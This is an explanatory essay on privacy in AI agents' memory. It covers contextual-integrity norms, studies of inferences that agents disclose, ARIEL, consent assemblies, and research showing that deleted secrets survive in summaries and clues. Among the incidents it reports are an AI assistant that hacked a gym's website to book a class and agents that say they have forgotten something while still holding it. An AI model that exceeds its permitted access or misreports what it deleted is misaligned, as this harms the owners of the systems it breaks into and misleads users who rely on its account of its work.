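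The comparison covered 207 cases in which the service, place and date were visible before and after the change. Disclosure fell from 16.4% to 7.7% with A-Mem, from 15.0% to 1.9% with MemGPT, and from 25.6% to 8.7% when the model received the original messages as separate items. A privacy filter that checked only for sensitive words would have treated both versions the same, although the version before the change was much more likely to expose the person.

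This is good evidence for Nissenbaum's view that the norms for separate facts don't determine what may be done with those facts once they are combined. It also means that checking each note before saving it, as a topic filter does, can't reliably prevent this kind of inference.

#### How far the results go

A model with nine billion parameters is much weaker than those behind the main assistants. The researchers also tried six other models, with 3 to 31 billion parameters, and every memory system made disclosures with every model, in 0.7% to 20.1% of cases. Greater ability had no consistent effect on disclosure. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen model tended to complete more tasks and disclose more when it reasoned before answering, while the larger of two Gemma models tended to complete more tasks and disclose less. We therefore can't tell from these results how often a leading assistant would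 make such disclosures.

Task completion was low throughout, and barely higher with memory than without it, which makes it hard to judge how much usefulness would be lost by making the system safer. But some tasks counted as complete only if the reply left out unrelated personal information, so part of the low score comes from replies that included such information. Replies were still more helpful with memory, averaging about 1.7 to 1.8 out of 3, compared with 0.9 without any history.

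The measure of disclosure is also strict. It would not count a reply that revealed Ana's treatment for depression but not the date, or a conclusion that the agent kept to itself and used to steer her choices. Language models graded the replies, and the researchers have not yet tested the systems with real users or had people check the grades systematically.

#### What reduces disclosure

A stronger privacy instruction roughly halved disclosure with MemGPT but made no clear difference with A-Mem, where disclosure went from 13.9% to 13.2%. Masking personal details in the notes eliminated disclosure but cut task completion with A-Mem from about 20% to 5%. Giving the model only the first note the system retrieved also eliminated disclosure, and completion fell less, to 13.2%. Breaking the links hardly changed overall completion, but the model refused more often and was less helpful on tasks that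 depended on the content of the notes.

Having a second model check each reply before it was sent worked best, with almost no disclosures and about 28% of tasks completed. But the researchers had told this checker what each task permitted. An ordinary assistant would have to work that out itself, and even if it disclosed nothing, it would still have made the inference.

It seems better for an agent to combine only the facts that a task requires. To suggest what to pack for 14 May, Ana's agent needs to know the date and might ask what kind of appointment it is, but it has no reason to look up the booking code.

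### The present and the distant future

MemJoin's secrets follow from the records, so a careful reader could confirm them, but many inferences are predictions. An agent might conclude from Ana's messages that she is depressed now, or that she will probably need a long sick leave within five years. Alexis Shore Ingber and Nazanin Andalibi call the difference "data distance", meaning how remote an AI system's output feels from the person it describes.

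Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider surveyed 598 people using vignettes that varied the kind of information, how far in the future it lay, and whether it went to advertisers, government agencies, technology firms or medical teams. Participants found it more appropriate to pass on inferences about the present than predictions about the distant future, especially when the information concerned someone's identity or a major life event. They also felt more strongly that information about the present belonged to them.

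Participants may have judged the forecast more harshly because Ana can't disprove it until the five years have passed, though the survey can't show that this was their reason. She can correct a mistaken claim about her health today. Wachter and Mittelstadt also cite the difficulty of verifying some inferences as a reason to treat them as high-risk when important decisions depend on them. Still, an accurate inference about her present health exposes a real secret, while a forecast could turn out to be wrong.

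Shore Ingber and Andalibi found it hard to give the inferences a purpose, because it is often unclear what such inferences are for. They settled on purposes in the public interest. People might judge the same inferences more harshly if an employer used them to choose between applicants.

What people accept may also depend on what they think everyone else accepts. Rader (2023), in *Data Privacy and Pluralistic Ignorance*, ran an experiment with 746 people about using mobile devices that can generate sensitive inferences. Participants were less willing to use the devices when the inferences were more invasive. Their choices also depended partly on what they believed other people did and thought, even though they were worried about privacy. In pluralistic ignorance, most people privately object to something but go along with it because they assume others approve. If that happens with AI assistants,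 widespread use could appear to reflect a norm that few users actually hold.

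## Who sets the norm when a context is new or people disagree?

Medicine, hiring and air travel had privacy norms long before AI agents existed, which gave us a way to judge Ana's agent. But some of what agents do is too new to have established norms. Suppose Ana's sister also has an agent, and it asks Ana's agent whether Ana would like a visit this weekend. Ana's agent has notes from several chats in which she said she was having a bad week. A close friend would probably tell her sister that, while a secretary would just say that Ana will be in touch. People have not yet had time to settle what one sister's agent may tell the other's.

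Contextual integrity judges an information flow by the norms of its context. The hardest objection to it is that a general assistant may be working in several contexts at once (here family, health and scheduling), and some contexts have no norms yet. Critics usually complain that the theory favours custom, but that complaint does not apply where no custom exists.

### Keep the theory or replace it?

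Jenkins and colleagues, who brought thirty experts together for an exercise in March 2026, report a dispute over whether to revise, supplement or replace contextual integrity. One position is that researchers must discard it to make room for new ideas, because agents don't yet work in a space with well-defined norms. Others think its basic intuition is sound but needs to be applied differently to agents. Jenkins and colleagues want new theoretical work either way, because agents help shape the norms by which people judge them. If assistants routinely answer questions like the sister's, families will come to expect an answer.

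Discarding the theory seems premature, because most of the sisters' case is not in doubt. Nearly everyone would object if Ana's agent told her sister's employer about her week, or repeated what she had said in therapy. The open question is how much a close relative's software may learn without anyone asking Ana. For new activities, Nissenbaum advises looking for an older one with a similar function, or working out a norm from the activity's purpose. Families exist partly so that people can look after each other, so there is a reason to tell the sister something. But the friend and the secretary are both reasonable comparisons, and they lead to different answers. The theory has no rule for choosing between them, so it needs to be supplemented with some way to do so.

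### A research agenda from Google

In October 2026, Google published a workshop report that treats appropriate behaviour as the central problem for agents. Google Research's announcement, *Open and Emergent Problems in Agentic Privacy and Security*, argues that agents must understand norms and be constrained by them. According to a Korean summary by Park (2026), *Google이 공개한 AI 에이전트 프라이버시와 보안의 51가지 이슈에 대한 워크숍 보고서*, the report came out of a November 2025 meeting in New York, has 66 authors, including Nissenbaum, and sets out 51 open problems. It contains no new model or test results.

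Park describes three difficulties behind these problems. People instruct agents in ordinary language, so it is hard to define exactly what an agent should do. Agents plan as they go, so testers have no fixed path through the program to check. And when an agent hands parts of a long task to other agents, its user can't easily supervise those agents. Asking the user to confirm every risky step only produces confirmation fatigue.

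The report counts a breach of norms as a failure even if nobody attacked the system. In one of its examples, an AI assistant in Australia hacked a gym's website in August 2026 to try to book an exercise class for its user. The user had asked for the booking, but that didn't make hacking acceptable. The report also rejects a simple ban on following instructions from strangers. If a comment on a children's website tells visitors not to swear, an agent posting there should comply.

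Its main design proposal is a contextual policy engine, which checks each action before the agent takes it and then allows it, refuses it or asks the user. This is sensible, but somebody has to supply the policy. Bagdasaryan (2025) explains in *Contextual Agent Security* that handwritten rules and permission requests have been good enough for most software because it acts in only a few contexts. An agent acts in too many for anyone to write all the rules by hand. For example, whether it should delete an email depends on what the email contains, why the user wants it gone and whether it is in a work or a personal account.

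### Borrowing norms from professions, law and companies

Professional duties are among the most detailed norms available. A doctor's duty of confidentiality, for example, has exceptions for hard cases. At the June 2026 symposium that Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider summarise, Sophia Wushanley discussed a doctor who must decide whether to report a patient's disease to the health authorities or warn people who may have caught it. Wushanley held that privacy is one value among several, and that public safety or justice sometimes justifies losing some of it.

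However, there is no profession of general assistants. If Ana's agent followed a therapist's rules, it would tell her sister nothing, even if Ana would have been glad of a visit. Professionals also rely on more than written rules, and an agent that borrowed only those rules would lack much of what makes them work. Jenkins and colleagues point out that doctors use tacit knowledge and unspoken cues that agents can't yet replicate.

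#### Tests that are already law

European law already has a contextual test, known as purpose limitation. The GDPR requires companies to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and not to use it later in ways incompatible with those purposes. To decide whether a new purpose is compatible, a company must consider how closely the new purpose is linked to the original one, the context in which the data was collected (especially the company's relationship with the person), the nature of the data, the possible consequences for the person, and safeguards such as encryption. Under the regulation's preamble, people's reasonable expectations also count.

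Under California's privacy regulations, a business should collect and use personal information for purposes that the consumer would reasonably expect, or for another disclosed purpose that is compatible with the context. Whether an expectation is reasonable depends on the consumer's relationship with the business, the type and amount of information, where the business got it, how clearly the business explained its purpose, and how obvious it was that other companies would be involved. For example, someone who gives a calling app their contact list to phone one friend probably expects the app to use the list only to connect that call.

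These factors largely overlap with the five parts of an information flow, so the law already works somewhat like contextual integrity. If Ana mentioned her depression so that her agent could plan her week, and the company then used that information to choose advertisements for her, the company would probably fail both tests.

The job application is harder to challenge legally, because the company could say that its purpose was always "to provide a personal assistant", which covers both planning a week and writing a letter. The broader the stated purpose, the less purpose limitation protects people, and general assistants have very broad purposes. California's test has another weakness. A company can help make a use expected by giving clear notice of it, so the company partly sets the standard it has to meet.

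Both laws also let consent override the contextual test. A European company doesn't need to show that a new purpose is compatible if the person has agreed to it, and a Californian business can ask for consent to a use that people wouldn't expect.

Neither law would apply much to the sisters. The GDPR exempts purely personal or household activities, so it would hardly regulate what Ana tells her sister, though it would still apply to the companies that run their agents. Jenkins and colleagues add that legal duties usually belong to particular roles, such as the provider of a system or the organisation that deploys it. These roles are hard to assign when one task passes through several companies' models and tools.

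#### The company's own rules

Companies can also write the norms themselves. In November 2026, Google released in preview a feature that uses a second model to check each action an agent proposes and can block those that break the rules (Pogorelec, 2026, *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call*). The rules are in plain language, and the system also compares the action with what the user wanted, according to UMass' *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise*.

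This makes a policy easy to enforce but doesn't make it a good one. A rule to "share customer details with partners where this improves the service" is as enforceable as one that protects Ana's diagnosis. Companies also have their own interests. Jenkins and colleagues compare two agents that nudge someone to stand up, one because their vital signs suggest a health risk and the other mainly because an insurer requires it. The user sees the same nudge in both cases. It can be just as hard for users to tell whose interests a sharing policy serves.

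### Learning from what the user decided before

Perhaps Ana's agent should learn her norm rather than look for a general one. In *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment*, Flemings, Yi and colleagues (2026) built a system called ARIEL that does this, and compared it with two of the other possible sources of norms, majority opinion and a model's judgment of what is normal.

ARIEL is meant to act only when an earlier decision implies an answer to the new request. For example, someone who let a bank have their full social security number to open an account would presumably also let it have part of the number for the same purpose.

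1. A language model reads the user's past decisions and sorts the details into ladders. One ladder runs from the least to the most sensitive data, another from the most to the least trusted recipients. There are similar ladders for the sender and for the transmission principle.
2. When a new request arrives, the software finds past requests that differ from it in at most one part.
3. The model places the part that differs on its ladder.
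4. A past yes carries over if the new request is no higher on the ladder. A past no carries over if it is no lower.
5. If more past decisions imply yes than no, the agent shares the data, and if more imply no, it refuses. If there is a tie, or nothing carries over, it asks the user.

If R′ is the old request and R the new one, the fourth step is:

(R′, yes) ⇒ (R, yes) if R ≤ R′

(R′, no) ⇒ (R, no) if R′ ≤ R

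Flemings and colleagues tested this on answers to two older surveys. The first was about which data a smart speaker's provider could pass to others, such as a partner or an advertising agency. The second was about sharing student data, such as a professor telling parents about poor grades. For 500 people from the first survey and 302 from the second, they gave the system 60 of each person's answers and had it predict ten more.

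They scored approvals and refusals separately with a measure called F1, which combines precision (the share of the system's approvals that the person also approved) and recall (the share of the person's approvals that the system found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A perfect score is 100%. These are the results for GPT-5:

| What GPT-5 relied on | Smart speaker: approvals, refusals | Requests answered | Student data: approvals, refusals | Requests answered |
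|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own sense of general norms | 27.1%, 78.3% | 100% | 62.9%, 55.6% | 100% |
| The survey's overall findings | 58.4%, 71.1% | 100% | 51.2%, 69.2% | 100% |
| The person's past answers | 79.0%, 90.6% | 100% | 74.0%, 82.9% | 100% |
| The same, with the option to abstain | 80.0%, 91.1% | 98% | 74.4%, 83.2% | 98% |
| ARIEL | 87.4%, 94.2% | 76% | 84.8%, 89.2% | 53% |

The model's own estimates of what is normal predicted individuals' answers poorly. It scored 78.3% on refusals in the smart speaker survey, slightly below the 78.6% that a program would have scored by refusing everything, since about 65% of the answers to be predicted were refusals. Microsoft and others are trying to make models more sensitive to norms, and the earlier tests suggest that training can help. But a model could learn the average view perfectly and still be wrong about Ana. This also matters for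 benchmarks such as CIMemories, whose labels came from a model.

Majority opinion did little better, even though it came from the same surveys, because people disagree. In another survey, summarised by Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider, 500 people judged 96 scenarios involving language models, and their judgements varied substantially between individuals as well as between contexts. Expectations may also differ between countries, and participants at the symposium gave the example of dating apps in Korea and the United States. *Contextual Integrity for AI Agents*, a Google-hosted CPDP session, lists fitting agents to "diverse cultural contexts" as one of its questions. A majority may also be resigned to a practice rather than approve of it, as the surveys of students suggested.

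#### How much did ARIEL add?

Past decisions predicted people's answers much better, and ARIEL did better still. In the student survey, ARIEL scored 10.4 points higher on approvals than GPT-5 with the option to abstain. Flemings and colleagues call this a 40.6% reduction in error, since the gap to a perfect score shrank from 25.6 points to 15.2.

ARIEL achieved most of this gain by returning 47% of the student requests to the user, since the scores exclude those requests. When Flemings and colleagues gave GPT-5 the person's past answers and looked only at the requests ARIEL had answered, GPT-5 scored 82.0% on approvals and ARIEL scored 84.8%, so ARIEL's logic added less than three points. Choosing which requests to return to the user is still valuable, and GPT-5 did it badly, abstaining on only 2% of requests. But with ARIEL, a user who had already made sixty decisions would still have to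 make nearly half of the new ones.

The ladders are also a crude model of privacy. In one that Gemini 2.5 Pro produced for a user, medical data is at the top and home security information is three steps below it. If that user let a doctor see their diagnosis for treatment, the rule implies that the doctor may also know about their burglar alarm for the same purpose, unless other past decisions outweigh this one. Contextual integrity is meant to prevent this mistake, because the diagnosis is relevant to a doctor and the alarm is not, whichever is more sensitive. Flemings and colleagues recognise the problem and note that someone might be less willing to share their income than their social security number with a parent, but feel the opposite way about a friend.

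The researchers also examined 20 of ARIEL's wrong decisions. Ten came from badly built ladders, often because a recipient such as a housemate had appeared only once or twice in the person's answers. Five came from putting something on the wrong rung. In the other five, people had contradicted themselves. One person had refused to share bank details for making transactions but accepted sharing them for no stated purpose.

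The test was easier than real life because Flemings and colleagues removed neutral answers from the smart speaker survey and, from the student survey, answers that a scenario was ambiguous or made no sense. This is reasonable for predicting clear preferences, but it excludes the unsettled cases where people most need help. The surveys also weren't about AI agents, and people's answers might have changed over time.

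Ana's own history wouldn't settle the question about her sister's visit. The first time the two agents talked, no earlier request would be close enough, so ARIEL would ask Ana. That is probably the right result, but ARIEL reaches it by falling back on consent because it has no norm to apply. ARIEL also treats all data as being about its user, so it could learn how freely Ana shares her own secrets, but not what Ana's sister would want the agent to say about her.

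### Letting a panel decide

Some norms have to be the same for everyone, or at least protect people who aren't users. In *From Clicks to Consensus*, Kyi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) propose that panels of ordinary people should set these norms. They call the panels consent assemblies and base them on the citizens' assemblies that Ireland used to consider abortion and same-sex marriage.

A regulator or a company would start by describing what it wants to do with people's data and why. Organisers of existing assemblies invite 10,000 to 30,000 people at random, then draw 30 to 200 members from those who accept, so that the panel resembles the population. Kyi and colleagues would also balance members' attitudes to privacy and hold separate assemblies for groups that face particular risks. Members would hear from the companies and from independent experts, then discuss the proposal in small groups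 with a neutral facilitator.

The panel could accept a purpose, such as improving a website's design, reject it, or accept it with conditions, such as a limit on how long companies may keep the data. It could then vary the answer by type of company or data. It would issue only recommendations that at least 75% of members supported. Regulators and companies would have to explain any recommendation they didn't follow, and a new panel would meet when the technology or the law changed.

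Kyi and colleagues work through two invented cases but haven't run an assembly. One case is similar to the problem of agent memory. In it, a start-up wants to train an image generator on photos that people uploaded to other websites years earlier, after agreeing to "sharing data with third parties". The panel includes people who never used those sites, since they may appear in other people's photos. It rejects the plan because the users couldn't have had this technology in mind when they agreed.

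An assembly could give Ana's sister a say that she doesn't get through any settings menu. For instance, it might decide that assistants may remember what users say about a relative's health but may not repeat it to anyone else. A company would also find it harder to sway assembly members who have spent days questioning experts than a user responding to a pop-up.

It is less clear that a panel's decision counts as consent. If 80 members of a 100-person panel accept a use of data, the other 20 have refused it, and millions of people outside the panel might refuse it too. The decision looks more like a contextual norm that people have adopted deliberately, and it may be easier to defend as one. Kyi and colleagues say that deciding by purpose is in line with contextual integrity.

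The 75% threshold protects people from narrow majorities, but the panel then gives no guidance where opinion is closely divided. Kyi and colleagues cite evidence that such division may be rare. In one study of past assemblies, three-quarters of proposed policies had more than 90% agreement, though members may have dropped the more divisive ideas before the final vote. Assemblies also take from a day to several months, so they suit broad defaults better than the details of a message to a sister.

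### When the company shapes what people expect

Any standard based on expectations gives companies a reason to manipulate those expectations, a practice Noah Apthorpe calls context gaming. For example, a company can borrow cues from a familiar setting. An assistant that speaks like a therapist could lead people to assume that their conversations are as confidential as therapy.

Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider report that Apthorpe proposes pairing contextual integrity with data minimisation, the GDPR rule that limits companies to the data they need for a purpose. Minimisation doesn't depend on what people are used to, but a company can define its purpose so broadly that almost any data becomes necessary. Apthorpe argues that the two tests' weaknesses are largely independent, so each test can catch problems that the other misses. The talk applied both tests to Discord's age checks and Meta's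 use of AI to personalise advertising.

A restaurant booking shows how the two can differ. Suppose the company behind Ana's agent starts attaching a "guest profile" to every booking, with her name, gluten allergy, birthday and usual spending on dinner. It introduces the feature with cheerful messages about restaurants that already know you. Two years later, most users surveyed say that this is how booking works.

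If we take that survey as evidence of the norm, the flow is now presumptively appropriate under contextual integrity. But it fails minimisation, because the restaurant doesn't need to know what Ana spends to book her a table for two on Friday. It needs a time, a party size and a name, and the kitchen needs to know about the gluten.

Ana's spending should be withheld from the restaurant, as minimisation requires. A restaurant could use that figure to decide who gets the good tables or which menu to offer, and Ana would never know. A full analysis under contextual integrity should reach the same conclusion, but people have little reason to carry one out once a flow looks normal, unless it fails the necessity test.

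The company might respond by changing its stated purpose from "booking a table" to "personalised hospitality". Sharing Ana's usual spending would then arguably be necessary, so data minimisation would no longer rule it out. Contextual integrity could still give grounds to object, if someone compares the sharing with older practice instead of the recent survey, because a friend who rang the restaurant for Ana wouldn't mention how much she spends.

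Using both tests therefore makes gaming harder, but a company could still weaken both at once by relaunching its product with a new purpose and a campaign to make it seem normal. It would help to take the purpose from the user's request instead of the company's notice, because rewording a privacy policy doesn't change the fact that Ana asked for a table.

Her birthday is a harder case. The booking doesn't require it, so an agent following minimisation would leave it out, but people have long told restaurants about birthdays when they wanted a cake. An agent that had to pass both tests would never mention it. When the tests give different results for something this harmless, the agent could ask Ana whether she wants a cake.

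## What remains in an agent's memory after a request to forget?

Even if an agent follows the right norms, its user may later change her mind. In March, Ana told her agent that she was in treatment for depression, so that it could plan her week around therapy. In October, before she starts applying for jobs, she asks it to forget this, and it replies that it has. That reply could describe any of four outcomes:

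| Outcome | What changes | What is left |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden | Ana no longer sees the item in her chats or list of memories | The item, which the agent can still use |
| Not retrieved | The software stops giving the item to the model | The item, in storage |
| Deleted at source | The software deletes her original message | Anything made from the message, and other messages that imply the same fact |
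| Unrecoverable | Nobody can work out the fact from what the system still holds | Nothing that reveals it |

Only the last of these is erasure. If the software reliably stops retrieving the item, that is at least revocation, because the agent no longer uses what Ana told it. Hiding the item is neither, and is arguably worse than doing nothing, because she will stop worrying about it.

The outcome she needs depends on what she wants to prevent. If she wants to keep her depression out of a job application, it is enough that the fact never enters the model's context again. If she is worried about a hacker, a court order or a curious employee of the company, the fact has to be unrecoverable.

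### What happens in current products

In autumn 2026, an investigation reported that one personal agent's "Forget" function hid messages from the user without erasing them. The source is a WebWire press release, *Your AI agent remembers. Can you trust it?*, about work by Mozilla and the AI institute Mila. It doesn't name the agent.

*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) gives examples from three better-known assistants. One user told ChatGPT a fact and asked it to forget it, but the fact came up again in the next exchange. Another deleted a fact from Copilot's saved memories, and Copilot said it would not retain it, but a later answer used the fact because it was still in the chat history. Gemini lets people delete individual prompts, but when a user deleted the messages that mentioned Paris, the remaining replies still revealed where the user lived. These are single demonstrations,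 so they don't show how often this happens, and the companies may have changed their products since Ohrimenko reported the problem to them.

OpenAI's help pages indicate that a memory summary can last 30 days longer than the deleted chat it came from, according to *One tap deletes a chatbot conversation* (Rojas, 2026). Data can also remain on a user's own device after deletion. *Researchers develop a new forensic tool that can recover deleted AI chats* (Priyadarshini, 2026) reports that a team at Georgia Tech can recover deleted conversations from AI apps that run locally.

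Some of these failures are ordinary software problems that a careful company could fix. Facts are harder to remove when the system has summarised them or the user's other messages imply them.

### Summaries outlive the original

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, planted secrets in long chat histories and tried to recover them after deletion. Each secret was a random code such as XQ7-VIOLET-3829. A model could hardly guess such a code, so if one appeared in a reply, it must have come from memory. The memory system stored either the raw messages, a list of key facts or a one-sentence summary of each session.

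Chen and colleagues compared five responses to a request to forget:

1. do nothing;
2. remove the code from the raw messages only;
3. remove it from the raw messages and rewrite the affected summaries from the cleaned text;
4. remove it everywhere and drop any notes left empty;
5. replace it everywhere with a marker saying that something has been redacted.

When the agent worked from key facts, cleaning only the raw messages left the code recoverable in 21% of cases with the model Gemma 3 12B and 22% with GPT-4o-mini. All three methods that also changed the summaries reduced both rates to zero.

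Gemma revealed the code in 21% of cases whether or not the original had been deleted. The rate was low only because the summaries had already dropped most of the codes. When Gemma worked from the raw messages, it revealed 79% of the codes.

This deletion test had only 50 instances, and zero failures in 50 independent cases is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6%. The test also used random codes, which are unlike most secrets. A model summarising Ana's chats would probably keep a diagnosis but not a meaningless code, so deleting the original could leave far more than 20% of real secrets behind. A code is also easy to find and remove because it always looks the same, whereas a search for "depression" would miss the note "mornings are hard".

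#### Secrets in pieces

*AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) also tests whether a secret can survive when no complete copy is left. It pairs agents that have the same model and background notes. One agent receives a secret, summarises its memory and then deletes the original message. The other goes through the same steps with a harmless message. If only the first agent can answer a question about the secret, the answer must come from something that survived deletion.

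A single direct question recovered the secret from the model Qwen2.5-7B in 68% of cases in one set of 200 pairs and 64% in another. The twins never produced it. The "summary" was just the agent's records joined word for word, so this first result mainly confirms that a model will repeat a secret that is still in its input.

In a second experiment, the secret was a code made of a region, a word and a number. The agent's memory held these in three separate records, along with a rule for combining them, but not the complete code. Three models still reconstructed it in 62% to 99% of cases. When Saleh and colleagues left out the number, no model recovered the whole code, but the replies still contained each of the other two parts in at least 66% of cases. A partial leak could still harm Ana, for example if an employer learned that she sees a psychiatrist but not what condition she has.

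An agent can also undo a deletion by saving the secret again. In one set of 76 cases where Qwen had recovered the secret, it repeated the secret in a new conversation all 76 times when it had been allowed to save its answer, and 64 times when it hadn't. The other two models showed smaller or mixed effects. A filter that stopped the agent from saving the exact secret again prevented this, but it didn't affect copies already in memory.

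Deleting every summary made from the original message and rebuilding those summaries from the surviving records reduced recovery to zero in every setting that Saleh and colleagues tested. But their software had a complete record of which summaries came from which messages, which a real memory system may lack. They describe the result as an upper limit on what this method can achieve.

### Tracing what came from what

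Lineage is a record of which stored items came from which messages. To keep one, the software has to log what was in the model's context each time the model wrote something.

Ohrimenko gives a precise rule for using it. A message taints a reply if the model had the message in its context when it wrote the reply. It also taints any later reply that the model wrote with a tainted reply in its context, and so on down the line. If *m* is the message Ana wants to delete, then the set of everything that depends on it is:

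Dep(*m*) = {*m*} ∪ Dep(*m*′) for every reply *m*′ written with *m* in context

To forget *m*, the system removes everything in Dep(*m*) and keeps the rest.

Suppose that in March Ana's agent read her message about depression and wrote a weekly plan that kept Thursday evenings free "to recover after therapy". In June it read that plan, but not her original message, and wrote a note that she finds therapy tiring. The note still depends on her message, through the plan. Similarly, an agent that can read only the last few messages in a conversation may still retain information from earlier ones by repeating it in its own replies.

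The rule is strict because it assumes that a model may have used anything it read. If Ana's agent had a mention of her depression in its context while it wrote a shopping list, the shopping list has to be deleted too. An assistant that read the whole chat history before every reply would have to delete every reply it wrote after the message she wanted forgotten. If Ana wanted to remove something she said in the tenth of a hundred exchanges, she would lose 91 replies.

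Ohrimenko therefore built a system called DeLLM, which gives the model only the most relevant past messages, so fewer replies depend on each one. In tests, it removed most of what it was supposed to while still answering questions about the rest. But DeLLM aims only to keep deleted messages out of the model's context. Ohrimenko notes that the messages don't have to be physically destroyed, so DeLLM alone would give Ana revocation without erasure.

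Adding lineage to an existing product can be fairly easy. *Forget the Lineage* (2026), which proposes cryptographic erasure for agent memory, added it to mem0, an open-source memory system, in about 140 lines of code. Whenever mem0 saves or updates a memory, the added code records everything the model had just read as that memory's parents. After a request to forget, the system deletes the message and its descendants, then has the model summarise the affected sessions again from what is left. Ana would lose the shopping list in its old form but get a new summary of everything else in that session.

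The work also exposed a flaw in mem0's delete function. Mem0 keeps the history of each memory as readable text in a second database. When someone deletes a memory, mem0 writes the old text into that history, so deleting a secret creates a new copy of it. Testers who only asked the agent questions would not have found this.

If the lineage has gaps, a deletion will miss some descendants without anyone noticing. Lin, Wang and Zhang (2026) point out in *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* that an agent may also turn a private fact into a reusable skill or a change to its own instructions. Deleting the original fact leaves these in place, and each may need its own method of removal.

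### When ordinary messages give the secret away

Lineage can lead the software to everything it made from Ana's message. It won't lead to other things that Ana said separately.

Suppose she once told her agent that she earns €4,000 a month. She wants it to forget this before it helps her negotiate a salary, in case it tells the new employer how little she would accept. The software deletes that message and everything made from it. But while planning her budget she also wrote these three messages:

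1. "My rent is €1,200 a month."
2. "Rent takes 30% of my pay."
3. "I have €2,800 left each month after rent."

None of them reveals her pay by itself, but any two do. The first and second give 1,200 ÷ 0.3 = 4,000, the first and third give 1,200 + 2,800 = 4,000, and the second and third give 2,800 ÷ 0.7 = 4,000. If the software deletes only one, the other two still reveal her pay, so it has to delete two.

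Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *MEMCUT*, turn this into a general condition. Let *D* be the messages that state the secret outright, and let *X* be everything the system deletes. A sufficient set is a smallest possible combination of other messages that reveals the secret, and 𝒮 is the collection of all such sets. The system has forgotten the secret if

*D* ⊆ *X*, and *X* ∩ *S* ≠ ∅ for every *S* in 𝒮

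The agent must delete every message that states the secret and at least one message from every combination that implies it. In Ana's case, 𝒮 contains {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3}. Deleting message 1 breaks the first two combinations but leaves {2, 3}. Deleting messages 2 and 3 breaks all three and lets the agent keep the record of her rent, which it needs for the budget.

#### How MemCut works

MemCut has 456 secrets in fifteen invented conversations, which average 2,893 messages and each cover one to three months of someone's work, family and social life. Some messages state each secret, and about eight others hint at it. The hints form about sixteen sets, each enough to infer the secret. Breaking every set requires deleting three messages on average and never more than five. Each secret also has about 27 decoys, which look related but reveal nothing.

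Zhang and colleagues designed the secrets and clues by hand, and GPT-6 turned them into dialogue. A separate model could infer 96% to 99% of the secrets from all the clues together. It could infer none from the most revealing clue alone, from the question alone, or after all the clues and disclosures were removed.

After each deletion, the model gets a multiple-choice question about the secret, with four options and the chance to decline. It has to choose correctly twice, with the options in a different order each time. In one condition, it sees only what the memory system retrieves for the question, which measures what the assistant would reveal. In the other, it sees every surviving record connected to the secret, which measures what someone could still work out from the memory store.

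Zhang and colleagues first deleted the messages that stated the secret, along with everything derived from them. They then had the system search for twenty related messages and had a language model choose ten of those to delete as well. These are the ranges across four models:

| Memory design | Statement deleted: assistant answers | Statement deleted: store reveals | Ten more deleted: assistant answers | Ten more deleted: store reveals |
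|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single messages, word for word | 57–60% | 96–99% | 8–11% | 41–46% |
| Whole sessions, word for word | 17–29% | 97–99% | 4–11% | 54–64% |
| MemoryBank (messages and daily summaries) | 40–44% | 93–99% | 13–17% | 72–76% |
| Nemori (topics rewritten as narratives) | 53–65% | 85–94% | 25–33% | 52–57% |
| LightMem (summaries without the original text) | 63–77% | 89–94% | 20–23% | 39–43% |

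After the first step, 85% to 99% of the secrets were still recoverable from the store. After ten more deletions, 39% to 76% still were, although five well-chosen deletions would have been enough to remove any one secret. Summaries can't be the main reason secrets remain, because the first two designs don't store any.

#### How far the results go

Because Zhang and colleagues built every secret so that ordinary messages would reveal it, these percentages don't mean that most real secrets would survive deletion. Nobody has measured how often ordinary messages reveal secrets in real conversations. Some of Ana's secrets may appear in only one message.

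The second condition also makes the task easier for the model, which gets exactly the right records out of thousands and four possible answers to choose from. A stranger browsing Ana's memory wouldn't know where to look, but someone who already suspects something, such as an insurer that wants to check whether a customer has been in treatment, is in a position similar to the model's.

### An agent that can't answer may not have forgotten

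MemCut shows that Ana can't reliably check a deletion by asking the agent what it knows. The first two memory designs in the table hold the same text, and both stores still revealed nearly every secret after the statement was deleted. But when Zhang and colleagues asked the assistants, the one that stored whole sessions answered only 17% to 29% of the questions, less than half as many as the one that stored single messages. It appeared to have forgotten more only because its search was worse at finding the clues.

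Zhang and colleagues measure this gap as the share of recoverable secrets that ordinary questions miss:

hidden-risk share = (store reveals − assistant answers) ÷ store reveals

For one of the models with single-message storage, the figures after all the deletions were 44.3% and 10.3%, so the hidden share was (44.3 − 10.3) ÷ 44.3, or 77%. Before any deletion, it was only 5% to 9% across the four models. The deletions therefore made the assistant's answers a much worse guide to what it still held.

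This probably happens because the clean-up and the later question both rely on the same search. The clean-up removes the clues that the search finds easily, so the clues that survive tend to be ones it has trouble finding. If the company behind Ana's agent improves its search next year, her agent could start bringing up things it seemed to have forgotten, without being told anything new.

Tests can also miss a secret that appears in a model's reply. In one part of Saleh and colleagues' study, two models scored zero for revealing secrets, but their replies contained the secret in about three-quarters of the 104 cases in one set. The models had put it in a part of the reply that the scoring program didn't read. *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (Hughes, 2026) reports a similar gap for information in the models themselves, rather than in external memory.

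How to check that an agent has forgotten a fact depends on what the company promises. If it promises only that the agent won't use the fact, asking the agent about it in many different ways is a reasonable test. If it promises deletion, someone has to inspect the memory store and everything made from the original. Lin and colleagues would also test the agent again after new information comes in or someone restores an old version.

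### Why the clean-up misses the clues

MemCut's clean-up could have failed because it deleted too few messages, because the model chose the wrong ones, or because the twenty candidates it chose from didn't include the right ones. Zhang and colleagues separated these explanations by varying the number of deletions and candidates on 144 of the secrets.

The main problem was that the first twenty candidates contained only about half of a secret's clues, because decoys often looked more like the request than the clues did. Even deleting all twenty left 43% to 51% of secrets recoverable in the single-message store and LightMem, and 66% to 72% in MemoryBank. Letting the model choose its ten deletions from sixty candidates instead of twenty helped more, reducing recovery by 12 to 24 percentage points.

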